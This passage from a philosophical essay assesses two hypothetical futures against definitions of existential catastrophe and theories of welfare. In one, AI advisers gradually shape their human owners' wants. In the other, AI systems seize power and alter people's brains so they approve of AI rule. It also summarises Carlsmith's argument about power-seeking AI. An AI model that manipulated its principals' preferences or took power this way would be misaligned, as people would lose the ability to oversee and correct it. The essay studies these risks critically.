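| Wu and colleagues | Skill | One experiment, before, during and after AI help | People solving logic puzzles |
| *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, on colonoscopies | Skill | Before and after centres introduced AI | Doctors |
| Sharma and colleagues | Risk of false beliefs and of handing over values or actions; dependence | Single conversations | Claude users |

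The effects might be larger in a ruling group. The owner has had AI teachers and advisers since childhood, and no study has followed anyone for a tenth of that time. An adviser that had worked with her for forty years could learn which claims persuade her, whereas the AI persuaders in the experiments were talking to strangers.

There are also reasons to expect smaller effects. An owner could pay several rival advisers to criticise one another's plans. She also has a fortune at stake, while people in the fraction experiments lost nothing by giving a wrong answer. Knowledge may help a little too, since AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. The elite debaters in this research only did the persuading, so their results don't show how easily an elite can be persuaded.

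So the evidence makes the early steps towards Case A believable. It doesn't establish that AI advisers would permanently change what powerful people want.

### Observations for and against Case A

Suppose the owner rejected three in ten of her adviser's plans when she was young and now rejects none. The adviser may have learned what she wants, or its plans may have shaped her wants. The record of signatures would be the same in both cases, so an assessor needs other evidence about whether the adviser or the owner changed.

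One way to find out is to have the owner write down what she cares about, and why, before she starts working with an adviser. If her later choices fit what she wrote, the adviser has probably adapted to her. If they fit the adviser's habits instead, that counts in favour of Case A. But people's wants also change with age, so she would have to be compared with people who had no adviser, and no such people exist by the time Case A is complete.

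An assessor could still assign advisers at random. Suppose that, of a thousand young owners, half get advisers that tend to favour expansion and half get advisers that tend to favour leaving things as they are. Ten years later, someone else interviews the owners, makes sure they know the same facts, and asks whether they want a bigger network for its own sake. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second say yes, then for at least half of the owners, whether they want this depends on which adviser they got. If the figures are nearly equal, the differences between advisers had little effect on this want, although something all the advisers had in common might still have shaped it.

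Other tests would identify the remaining effects. To test owners' skill, an auditor could hide a serious mistake in a few plans and count how many owners noticed it. Owners could also spend six months without an adviser, to see whether they made decisions or put them off. Finally, an independent team could draft plans that the adviser had left out. If owners often chose one of those, the adviser had been steering their choices by limiting their options, without changing what they wanted.

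Evidence against Case A would include owners regularly refusing plans and getting them changed, keeping advisers that contradict them, or disagreeing with one another as much as people do now. Contentment by itself would not be evidence either way, because owners would be content both if their advisers served them well and if their advisers had taught them what to want. Even clear evidence that the wants came from the tools would not settle whether those wants deserve less weight, since everyone's wants have some source.

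The most informative comparison would have to begin early, while some children still grow up without AI advisers.

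## Testing the outcome against definitions of existential catastrophe

If someone ran that comparison and found that the shipping owner's wants did come from her advisers, that would be a reason to worry about Case A, but it wouldn't make Case A an existential catastrophe, the category that includes extinction. That term has several definitions, and people who use it may not mean the same thing. Nearly all the definitions require a permanent loss, so we will assume for now that both cases are permanent.

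*Existential risk*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, quotes Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Intelligent life survives in both cases, so whether they count as existential catastrophes depends on the second half of the definition. An assessor has to decide whose potential matters, what to compare the outcome with, and how large a loss is drastic.

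### Bostrom's two classifications

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted the possible disasters into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly. In a crunch, human life goes on but can never become posthuman, his word for a stage far beyond present human abilities. In a shriek, a posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses almost everything people value.

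Of the four categories, Case A is most like a whimper, because competition led there slowly and nobody decided on it. But a whimper requires almost everything of value to disappear, and the owners still have their health, their education and each other. People disagree about whether ten million contented people are a tiny remnant or a decent ending. Case A could also be called a crunch, because the machines gained the new abilities and the humans didn't.

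Case B is closer to a shriek, though the usual examples of shrieks are much nastier. Moore (2016), in a summary of Bostrom's classes, describes a badly designed superintelligence that makes people miserable for ever, which he likens to the computer that torments the last humans in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". His other example is a small group that uses the first superintelligence to rule at everyone else's expense. The people in Case B are comfortable and approve of their rulers, but it can still count as a shriek because Bostrom's test is how little of the possible good a civilisation achieves.

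*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) proposed four new classes of existential catastrophe based on technological maturity, the point at which productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. Humanity may die out before that point (extinction), survive without ever reaching it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a form that is dismal and beyond repair (flawed realisation), or reach it with good prospects and later ruin them (subsequent ruination).

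Under this scheme, a world's class depends partly on its history. Case B could belong to any of three classes, and a person living in it would notice no difference. If the AI systems stopped improving their technology once everyone approved, it is permanent stagnation. If they had nothing left to invent, it is a flawed realisation. If they took over only after people had governed themselves well for a century with mature technology, it is subsequent ruination.

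Whether Case A meets the definitions depends largely on whether the automated workers are conscious and how well their lives go. One of Bostrom's examples of a flawed realisation is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness. If the workers feel nothing, Case A is that civilisation with ten million humans added. If the workers have good lives, it is hard to call the outcome "dismal".

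### Ord's dystopias

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) takes losing our potential to mean getting locked into a bad set of futures. Besides extinction and collapse, this could be an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible state with "little or no value".

Toby Ord divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum wiki entry *Dystopia* gives examples. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the arrangement. Scott Alexander imagined a society where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but none can safely be the first to stop. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the others, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most of the inhabitants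 want it. The entry's example is Bostrom's world of mindless outsourcers, who might insist that their lives are worth living even though they are not conscious.

Case A came about in the way undesired dystopias do, but its owners like it by the time it is complete. Case B begins as an enforced dystopia, since many people resent it, and becomes a desired one when the AI systems operate on them, although nobody's rights, income or surroundings change that day. Anyone who classifies a future by Ord's types should therefore give a date. Ord counts all three types as existential catastrophes, so the label "desired" is no reassurance. It mainly means an assessor should not expect any resistance.

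It is less clear that either case is a dystopia. "Little or no value" could mean little in absolute terms. On that reading, neither case seems to qualify, since people in Case B still fall in love and raise children. It could also mean little compared with what humanity might have had.

The EA Forum entry uses the comparative reading. It suggests that even a very pleasant world might be an existential catastrophe under classical utilitarianism, which judges a world by its total happiness. If everyone lived forever as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, most of the attainable value would still be missing. The owners in Case A live about that well. The entry also notes that the mindless outsourcers may be no catastrophe to someone whose ethics focuses on suffering. Such a person might rank the version of Case A in which the workers feel nothing among the best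 futures available, because hardly anybody in it would be in pain.

### Definitions that turn on control

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the case for worry in six premises. The first five lead to a scenario in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower nearly all humans. The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, which he loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. This scenario doesn't require a single ruling AI. He points out that chimpanzees have no power in the world even though no one human or institution runs it.

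Carlsmith considers why someone might accept his first five premises but reject the sixth, which looks much weaker if AI systems would build a good future without us. He doubts that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want what is right. If people program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to be winning, or relieving poverty. He finds it harder to assess whether intelligent agents will be kind because cooperation benefits them, but thinks it unwise to rely on this when the AI systems are much stronger than us. He also mentions, without pursuing them, the possibilities that AI systems might be conscious and happy, or share some human aims.

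He also denies that humans have "some deep right to power" over the AI systems they build. Sharing power may be the right path, but he thinks people should choose it deliberately and with full knowledge of what they are doing.

Case B fits his sixth premise well, since the AI systems hold all the power and no human meant them to. Case A fits less well because its AI systems never sought power and each did what its owner asked. The outcome was still unintended, so the premise could cover Case A if the owners have really lost their power. Whether they have depends on what would happen if many of them refused their plans at the same time.

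Sienicki and Sienicki would need the same information, because they count a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to regain it. The loss must also be extensive enough to curtail humanity's future potential. They accept that deciding this involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests should be represented.

People in Case B have no vote, veto or important property, so they have no obvious way to regain their influence. The owners in Case A do have a way if a mass refusal to sign would stop the machines, and in that case they are not permanently disempowered. If the machines would carry on anyway, signing gives the owners no control.

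The outcome is harder to classify if a refusal would work but no owner will ever want to refuse. Carlsmith discusses a similar puzzle, writing that it is open to him to jump out of a window even though he won't. In the same sense, a wonderful future is open to the owners in Case A, and to the AI systems in Case B, if they ever wanted one. Counting everything open in that sense as remaining potential seems too generous, since almost no future with survivors and working technology would then have lost its potential. A means of recovery is hardly realistic if nobody has any real chance of using it.

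### Trajectories

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) plots whole futures as curves over time. It describes four classes, which can overlap. Civilisation may stay much as it is (status quo), suffer serious harm (catastrophe), change fundamentally through new technology (technological transformation) or spread into space (astronomical). Both test cases are technological transformations. Whether they are also catastrophes depends on what the vertical axis measures.

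In Case A the number of humans falls from eight billion to ten million, a loss of almost 99.9%. On a graph this would look like mass death, although nobody killed anyone. If each automated worker counts as a member of the population, the same graph shows a 125-fold increase. Baum and colleagues urge particular care in choosing what to measure over such long periods, since even population may stop being a meaningful measure once something other than *Homo sapiens* leads civilisation.

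The curve for quality of life can also fall below zero, the flat line that follows extinction. Baum and colleagues call a person's experience negative when she would rather be unconscious than have it, and the curve would be below zero if most lives were like that. Nothing in either test case suggests that the humans' lives are negative, but the workers' lives might be.

### The verdicts

| Definition or classification | Case A, if permanent | Case B, if permanent |
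|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Whimper, if almost everything of value has gone | Shriek |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Flawed realisation if the workers feel nothing; doubtful if their lives go well | Stagnation, flawed realisation or subsequent ruination, depending on its history |
| Ord | Undesired in origin, desired once complete; a dystopia only on the comparative reading | Enforced, then desired; a dystopia on the comparative reading, disputable on the absolute one |
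| Carlsmith | Yes, if the owners' right to refuse is empty | Yes, unless the AI systems' future is very good |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | No, if a mass refusal would work and could realistically happen | Yes, if the loss is great enough to curtail humanity's potential |
| Baum and colleagues | Technological transformation; a catastrophe by human numbers, a boom by total numbers | Technological transformation; also a catastrophe if the loss of numbers or freedom counts as serious harm |

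Case B comes out worse under almost every definition, but most of the verdicts are conditional, mainly because the definitions leave three choices to the assessor.

### Whether AI successors are part of humanity

Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" covers intelligent machines as well as people. Baum and colleagues are more explicit, counting as human any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, including one led by machines that humans or their descendants engineered. Part of their reason is that our biological descendants will probably become another species over very long periods anyway, which would count as extinction under a definition limited to *Homo sapiens*. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Ord extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that we bring into being.

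Sienicki and Sienicki treat the extinction of *Homo sapiens* as an existential catastrophe, but only on the assumption that it would end the prospects that matter. They write that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects must define what continuity requires and revise the classification.

A 2015 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) is more sympathetic to the machines. It argues that a superintelligence would be a human artefact, or the descendant of one, and that if it treated people ruthlessly, this would only reflect the obstacles they had put in its way. The essay calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", transhumanism being the movement to use technology to go beyond human limits.

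Descent alone is a weak test. Consensus-1, the AI that exterminates humanity in *AI 2027*, descends from human work, and so do the mindless outsourcers. If descent were enough, neither outcome would count as the loss of humanity. Something else has to carry over, such as consciousness or concern for others. Ord's condition that the successors be moral agents helps, but it would exclude happy creatures that can't reason about right and wrong, and cruel creatures could still meet it.

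Whether Case A is an existential catastrophe can depend on whether the workers count as part of humanity. If they don't, humanity has been reduced to ten million people with little to do. If they do and they live well, humanity has more than a trillion members and may be thriving.

In Case B, if the AI systems count as part of humanity, then humanity hasn't been permanently disempowered, because some of its members hold all the power. But those members rule the rest and have operated on people's brains to keep them quiet. This is an enforced dystopia of a familiar political kind, so counting the AI systems as part of humanity doesn't excuse what they did.

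### Which future to compare it with

Ord deliberately leaves open how to measure humanity's potential. It could be the value of the best future open to us, or the value we should expect if humanity followed the best possible policy. Carlsmith discusses another option, the expected value of the future as things stand, which is the average value of all possible futures weighted by their likelihood.

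Let v be the value of Case A, V_best the value of the best future that was open before it, and V_exp the expected value. The share lost is

1 − v / V_best on the first baseline, and 1 − v / V_exp on the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V_best is 1,000, V_exp is 100 and v is 70. Case A then loses 93% of the value of the best future, which makes it an existential catastrophe by the first measure, but only 30% of the expected value, which makes it a serious disappointment by the second. A more pessimistic assessor, who thought extinction likely and put V_exp at 35, would count Case A as a gain by the second measure, because it is worth twice what she expected.

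Carlsmith points out that under the expected baseline, a discovery in astronomy could, strangely, count as an existential catastrophe, because learning that the universe is much smaller than anyone had thought could drastically lower the expected value of the future. The expected baseline also requires an estimate of how well things will go otherwise, and nobody has a good one. The best-possible baseline doesn't need that estimate or depend on how optimistic the forecaster is, but it raises the question of which futures are actually possible.

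The better baseline depends on the purpose. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing Case A needs to know what would probably happen instead, so it should use expected value. The best possible future is more useful to someone choosing what to aim for.

### Whether losing control is bad in itself

If people had debated Case A for a century, understood it fully and voted for it, and everything afterwards were exactly the same, someone who cares only about results should see no improvement. Carlsmith would probably object much less, because people would have chosen the path knowingly. Someone who thinks self-government is part of a good life would still object on behalf of later generations, who never voted.

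Control may also matter because it lets people correct mistakes. Carlsmith closes with a similar point, that he wants to avoid losing control before humanity is mature enough to understand what is at stake in the different paths. On that view, the loss is much more serious if the AI systems are bad at noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, suggests a different reason to condemn Case B. It argues that those who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently, by removing some ways of being human and installing another under their own rules. The chapter argues that genocide, described this way, fits Bostrom's definition because it permanently constrains humanity's potential, and it criticises him for not building this into his philosophy.

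The AI systems in Case B killed no one, so the comparison applies only to the remaking. But they removed one way of being human, being someone who objects, and made the change heritable. An assessor who accepts the chapter's argument can call the operation itself the catastrophe without first working out how happy people are. The argument applies less strongly to Case A, where ways of life also vanished but nobody set out to remove them.

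### When a good future counts as a catastrophe

So far the owners' contentment has counted in Case A's favour, but on Assadi's argument it isn't enough. He writes that value erosion only has to leave the future dramatically short of what would ideally have been possible, not reduce its value to zero.

His main premise is that the best possible future could easily be many times better than a merely good one, because the number and quality of future lives could both vary enormously. Competition doesn't reliably favour what is good, so an evolutionary future could be pleasant but fall so far short of the best one that it would still be an existential catastrophe.

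Baum and colleagues use an estimate that 22% of Sun-like stars have Earth-like planets, which would give the galaxy billions or tens of billions of them. Suppose people could settle ten billion planets and each could hold as many good lives as Earth. A civilisation that never left Earth would then have one ten-billionth of the good lives it could have had, however well it treated its citizens.

Quality can produce a large gap even without space travel. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that a future close to the best possible is a narrow target, which a peaceful and prosperous civilisation could easily miss. A toy calculation shows one way this could happen. Let the value of a future be the product of ten features, such as freedom and the treatment of non-human minds, each scored from 0 to 1. A civilisation that scores 0.8 on all ten has done well at everything,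 yet

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

so it has lost 89% of the best future. If the scores were averaged instead of multiplied, it would have lost only 20%.

The argument therefore depends on one's ethics. Baum and colleagues mention theories that value the average quality of life, and others that value humanity's survival and flourishing regardless of population size. On those theories, the ten billion empty planets may be no loss. The multiplication also needs to be justified, since it assumes that a failure in one respect spoils everything else.

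An obvious objection is that this makes almost every future catastrophic. In the toy calculation, a civilisation needs to score more than 0.93 on every feature to keep half of the value. A free and happy Earth that lasted a billion years would belong in the same category as extinction, and a category that covers both seems of little use. It might even be dangerous, because people who believed that ordinary good futures were catastrophes might gamble on a world government to avoid them, despite the risk of global tyranny.

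One reply is that the definition isn't wrong just because most futures meet it. Most lottery tickets lose, and that doesn't show that people have misunderstood "losing". An assessor can still report how much value each future loses and treat the worst ones as worst. This works if the range of values is modest, but the argument is striking because it assumes a very wide range. If the best future is ten billion times better than a happy Earth, then extinction loses 100% of the possible value and the happy Earth loses 99.99999999%, so the percentages barely distinguish them.

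A better reply is that a happy Earth still has its "potential" if its people could settle other planets or change their minds about how to treat other creatures. Falling short becomes a catastrophe only when something closes off the better futures, as Ord's discussion of lock-in suggests. Most good societies would then not count as catastrophes for as long as they could realistically change course.

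Under this reply, a happy Earth that could never improve still counts as an existential catastrophe, which some people will find too harsh. Case A also becomes harder to excuse, because the owners in that case may have good lives and a legal right to change everything, but they don't want to use that right, and nobody knows whether the machines would obey them if they did.

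## Weighing the welfare of the humans and the automated workers

Whether the owners have good lives depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. Desire theorists think a life goes well if the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and running one's own life, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

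A hedonist would rate both cases highly. The shipping owner's days are pleasant regardless of who wrote the plan she signs. Most desire theorists would agree, since she wants to sign and does. Some count only the wants a person would keep if she knew all the relevant facts. That condition excludes very few wants here, because the AI systems in Case A answer the owners truthfully and the people in Case B know what the AI systems did to them. A desire theorist who still objects has to argue that wants formed in this way count for less, which is a separate question about changed preferences.

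An objective-list theorist can object that the owner has friends, health and an education but little achievement, since she has never run anything and a plan she couldn't have drafted is hardly her own achievement. The people in Case B also lack power, but their private lives may go about as well as hers, because love, children and music are on nearly every list. The usual objection to such lists is that someone has to decide what belongs on them, and an owner who has never wanted to run a shipping network may reasonably ask why running one would be good for her.

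### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument against hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes in her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If they are right to refuse, something besides experience matters.

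The owner is not in Nozick's machine, because her ships really sail and her friends exist, though nobody knows whether she has any real part in running the business. Case B is a little closer to the machine, because the AI systems produced people's approval directly. But those people understand the situation they approve of, and both the situation and their friendships are real. So someone can refuse to enter Nozick's machine and still think that both lives are fairly good.

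The refusal may also come partly from habit. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and to say whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about life outside, nearly half chose to stay. If an owner turned down our world for hers, or we turned down hers for ours, the choice might reflect the same attachment to a familiar life.

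An assessor needs numbers to compare the humans with the workers. Here 1 stands for a good human life by present standards, and 0 for a life that is neither better nor worse for the person than no life at all. A hedonist might give the owner 0.9, and an objective-list theorist who values achievement highly might give her 0.3. A figure of 0.5 is an unmeasured compromise between the two.

### Whether the workers matter

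*Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) surveys what philosophers think a being needs to have moral status. Many require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some think consciousness is enough, even if nothing ever feels good or bad to the being. Others think a being can matter because it wants things, even if it has no experiences.

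The choice between theories of welfare therefore affects the workers more than the owners. Under hedonism, a delivery robot with no experiences has a welfare of zero. Under a desire theory, it might benefit from each delivery it completes, if it wants to complete them in the relevant sense and wanting doesn't require consciousness. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Mogensen, describes arguments that others should care whether a being is free and gets what it wants even if it experiences nothing. If those arguments are right, an assessor can't ignore the workers just because she is sure they are unconscious.

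Philosophers also disagree about whether all beings with moral status count equally. Some hold that pains of equal intensity and duration matter equally, whether a mouse or a human feels them. Others would give the human's pain more weight.

A trillion workers, as in Case A, is a modest number for such an economy. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman points out that a human brain runs on 20 watts. He estimates that the Earth could sustain about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 artificial equivalents of a brain for each person. For eight billion people, that would be 400 trillion. If computers became as efficient as brains, the workers in Case A would need about 20 trillion watts, comparable to humanity's energy use today.

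### What selection for work would do to them

Bostrom thought that competition might leave the workers joyful, anxious or without any experiences, and Assadi leaves open how good such a future would be. Hanson, Caplan and Alexander have debated this at length in the case of ems, the copied human minds in *The Age of Em*.

Hanson's view is favourable. He writes that ems would be poor and work long hours but need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or sudden death. Because nearly all of them would be poor, poverty wouldn't carry the low status it does in a rich country. They would have excellent entertainment and could retire when they were no longer competitive. He advises readers who dislike this future to look at it first from its typical residents' point of view and find out what they enjoy and take pride in.

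In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, Caplan asked why the ems' creators wouldn't use threats of pain and death to make them work. Hanson argues in his book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't help much. Caplan answered that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and Caplan thinks their fear of execution motivated them very well.

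Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had used dozens of articles on productivity and never found one claiming that tortured or robot-like workers did best in modern jobs. That is some evidence, but people in modern jobs can nearly always leave, so we can't learn much from research on them about workers who can't. The dispute is largely about what ems would be like. Caplan checked a sample of the book's claims and called it 80% wrong. Hanson recounted and got 63%, or 31% after excluding the disagreements that came from Caplan's belief that ems would be docile and robot-like.

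According to Hanson, Caplan also doubts that robots can be conscious. If they can't, threatening them hurts nobody, so Caplan's point about pain is mainly a problem for people who share Hanson's view of ems.

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander admits that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to ems who are really happy working eighteen hours a day because employers selected people who feel that way. He still objects, pointing out that *Brave New World* also has plenty of food and full employment, and he is prepared to defend his own values even if they are provincial and arbitrary.

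He also describes how an employer might produce contentment. One em takes a holiday every day, and each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, although at any moment 99.9% of the company's ems are at work. An assessor would do better to ask the copies how the working day felt than how their lives had gone, because they would answer the second question by happily describing days that only the original had lived through.

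Alexander expects employers to go further and adjust the workers' minds, with something like a stimulant that keeps attention from drifting, or a switch that controls a worker's feelings of reward. He isn't sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious, because they wouldn't be doing anything interesting with their consciousness. This is a weak reason to leave their welfare out of the assessment, since a person with a toothache can suffer without doing anything interesting with her consciousness.

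In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander undervalues work. Alexander writes long essays on top of a full-time job as a psychiatrist, so he is the sort of person employers in an em economy would want to copy, largely unchanged. Breaks make people more productive, letting their minds wander helps them notice hidden problems, and love and sex help them form relationships. Competition might therefore preserve much of the human mind. A commenter on the post objected that a version of an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over an industry, so competition would favor removing more and more of the mind.

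Hanson's defence is strongest for the early ems, who are close copies of successful people. He says that he offers no long-term assurances. The workers in Case A need not descend from human brains, and they have been through about three centuries of competition, so there is little reason to assume that they feel about work as Alexander does.

### Adding up Case A

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the workers are conscious. If they are, each has a welfare of either +0.01 or −0.01, a life very slightly better or worse than nothing. Then

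humans: 10,000,000 × 0.5 = 5 million

workers: 1,000,000,000,000 × 0.01 × (±0.01) = ±100 million.

The total is 105 million good lives' worth of welfare if conscious workers would be slightly happy, and −95 million if they would be slightly miserable. The dispute over theories of welfare hardly changes these totals if it concerns only the owners. If the owners' lives scored a full 1, the second total would rise only to −90 million.

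All the inputs are invented, so the total is less useful than knowing how far they would have to change to reverse its sign. If conscious workers would be slightly miserable, the total is negative whenever the chance of consciousness is above one in 2,000. An assessor who thinks a worker's welfare counts for less than a twentieth of a human's gets a positive total even if the workers would be miserable. If she keeps the 1% chance of consciousness and gives the workers full weight, but doesn't know whether they would be happy or miserable, the total is negative if she thinks misery is more than 52.5% likely.

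In Case B, a billion humans at 0.5 each would contribute 500 million. The number of AI systems is unspecified, but a trillion slightly miserable ones, each with the same 1% chance of being conscious, would not make the total negative.

The −95 million is an average, and no version of Case A would actually produce that total. If the workers share a design, probably all of them are conscious or none are. In that case, total welfare has a 99% chance of being 5 million and a 1% chance of being about −10 billion. Mogensen points out that someone can accept probabilities like these without agreeing that a gamble should be valued by its average outcome. One person might ignore so small a chance, while another might think that no number of comfortable owners could justify a 1% risk of a trillion miserable workers.

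The sum also assumes it is clear what counts as one worker. If one system holds a thousand conversations at once, it could count as one worker or a thousand. If a worker thinks a thousand times faster than a person, an afternoon for the owner lasts several months for the worker. Either detail could change the workers' total a thousandfold, far more than the difference between 0.3 and 0.9 for the owners.

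Some people reject this method because nobody experiences the total. Each worker in the unhappy version has a life only slightly worse than nothing, and it seems odd that enough such lives could outweigh ten million good ones. The happy version has a similar problem, because if the workers were certainly conscious, their welfare would add up to 10 billion, more than that of eight billion people with good lives. This is an example of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Adding up welfare also leaves out rights, since the total would be the same whether the workers had agreed to work or had never been asked.

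Mogensen describes a way to keep adding up welfare but avoid this result. Each life gets two scores, one for higher goods such as autonomy, art and scientific understanding, and one for ordinary pleasure and pain. The method totals each score separately and uses the second total only to break ties in the first. If the workers score zero on the higher goods and the owners score above zero, the owners' scores determine the ranking, however many workers there are and however they feel. But the owners may lack autonomy, so this approach needs them to have some other higher good. It also makes the misery of a trillion workers irrelevant, which many people will find as hard to accept as the original problem.

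### When a surviving world is worse than none

An empty world contains no welfare, so it scores zero. On the total view, which ranks worlds by the sum of welfare, a surviving world is worse than none if

N_h w_h + p N_w w_w < 0,

where N_h and N_w are the numbers of humans and workers, w_h and w_w are their average welfare, and p is the chance that the workers are conscious. Case A meets this condition if its workers would be slightly miserable.

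But human extinction wouldn't necessarily leave the world empty. Mogensen makes this point about an old objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that only suffering counts. The objection is that the theory recommends killing everyone painlessly. But the extinction of humans alone might not reduce suffering, because other creatures would remain. Similarly, if the owners in Case A died out and the machines carried on, the world would lose the owners' 5 million and the workers would be no better off. Case A can therefore be worse than an empty world and still better than the same world without humans.

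Hanson and Caplan disagree about how much that difference matters. In Econlib's *Robin’s answers to my three questions* (2016), Hanson scores futures from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best. He gives a 2 to a future in which humans never develop any form of AI and eventually die out naturally. Reaching the em stage gets a 5, partly because civilisation then has a decent chance of continuing. If biological humans die out a year later, the score falls to 4.9. Caplan answered that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that infinitely many ems wouldn't make up for it. Hanson protested in the comments that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the value of the whole future is huge. That reply doesn't really address Caplan's objection, which was that no gain to the ems could compensate for the harm, whatever its size.

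On **critical-level views**, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive level c, and each life contributes its welfare minus c. If c is 0.02, a slightly happy worker with welfare 0.01 contributes −0.01, so adding such workers makes the world worse.

**Person-affecting views** hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. A common version treats adding a happy life as neutral and adding a miserable life as bad. Mogensen shows that this version doesn't immediately imply that extinction is better than survival whenever some future lives will be miserable, though it may seem to because the happy lives can't make up for the miserable ones.

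His argument uses two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. At first only Afryea exists, with a welfare of 5. Adding Beom-seok at a welfare of 1 is supposed to be neutral, so it doesn't make the world worse. A world in which both have 4 is better than this second world, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. It therefore can't be worse than the world where Afryea lived alone at 5, even though she has lost a point and the only other change is the supposedly neutral addition of Beom-seok. On this view a happy life can cancel out something bad and, by the same reasoning, something good. Survival with a mixture of good and bad lives may then be neither better nor worse than extinction. Mogensen's defence of survival assumes that there are not too many bad lives, and a trillion miserable workers would probably be too many.

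| View | Case A if conscious workers would be at +0.01 | Case A if conscious workers would be at −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 105 million: better than an empty world | −95 million: worse |
| Critical level of 0.02 | −95.2 million: worse | −295.2 million: worse |
| Person-affecting, with happy additions neutral | Neither better nor worse, if nothing else matters | Probably worse |

On critical-level views, workers with short lives are especially likely to fall below the level of lifetime welfare at which adding a life makes the world better. Mogensen mentions Hanson's short-lived em copies as an example. An hour-long life may contain too little welfare to reach that level, however pleasant it is, so a thousand such copies could make the world worse even if one worker who lived all thousand hours would make it better. Some philosophers would lower the level for creatures with little sense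 of their own past and future, but Mogensen notes that this brings back the repugnant conclusion.

### What people think is bad about extinction

Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that lead to it. They would see nothing to regret if the last owners in Case A chose to have no children and died of old age. They would also think the owners' survival matters only for its value to the people concerned.

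Others think extinction brings a further loss even when nobody suffers, because it ends human happiness, art and science, and perhaps removes the only beings who can act for moral reasons. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it would be a terrible crime for everyone to refuse to have children. Case A avoids part of this loss, since the owners can still love one another and visit museums. But if the machines make all the discoveries and the owners aren't interested, it is less clear that human science has survived.

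A few philosophers think the world would be better without people, though most of them condemn killing anyone to bring that about. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because the pain in a life is bad, while a person who never exists doesn't miss the pleasure. Mogensen objects that Benatar, too, assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Someone who agreed with Benatar might welcome the peaceful decline in Case A, but not if she knew that a trillion new minds might have replaced the missing people.

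Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how non-philosophers judge extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with about 2,500 participants in Britain and the United States. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit had argued, using 99% instead of 80%, that the second step, from near-extinction to extinction, is a much bigger loss than the first. Only about a quarter of participants agreed in the basic version, and most thought the deaths of the first 80% made the bigger difference. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, nearly half thought the second step was bigger. About three-quarters thought so when the researchers said survivors would go on to a very long future, better than the present in every way.

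So most people seem to care about losing the future mainly when they expect it to be good. The researchers didn't ask about a future like Case A, and a long, comfortable life without power might impress people less than a utopia. People may not even judge a future by its comfort. In *Choices*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson cites a study in which people evaluating possible societies in 2050 cared mostly about whether future people would be honest, warm and caring, and little about pleasure, wealth or freedom. The description of Case A doesn't cover how the owners treat one another.

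## Deciding whose preferences count when preferences have been changed

A desire theorist rates life in Case B highly because the people there get what they want. But many of the first generation wanted something else before the AI systems operated on them, so an assessor has to decide whether to go by their earlier or later wants.

Before the operation, one of these people might rate a free life at 8 out of 10 and a kept life, with every comfort but no power, at 2. Afterwards she might rate the free life at 5 and the kept life at 9.

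| Whose ratings count | Free life | Kept life | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers before the operation | 8 | 2 | Free |
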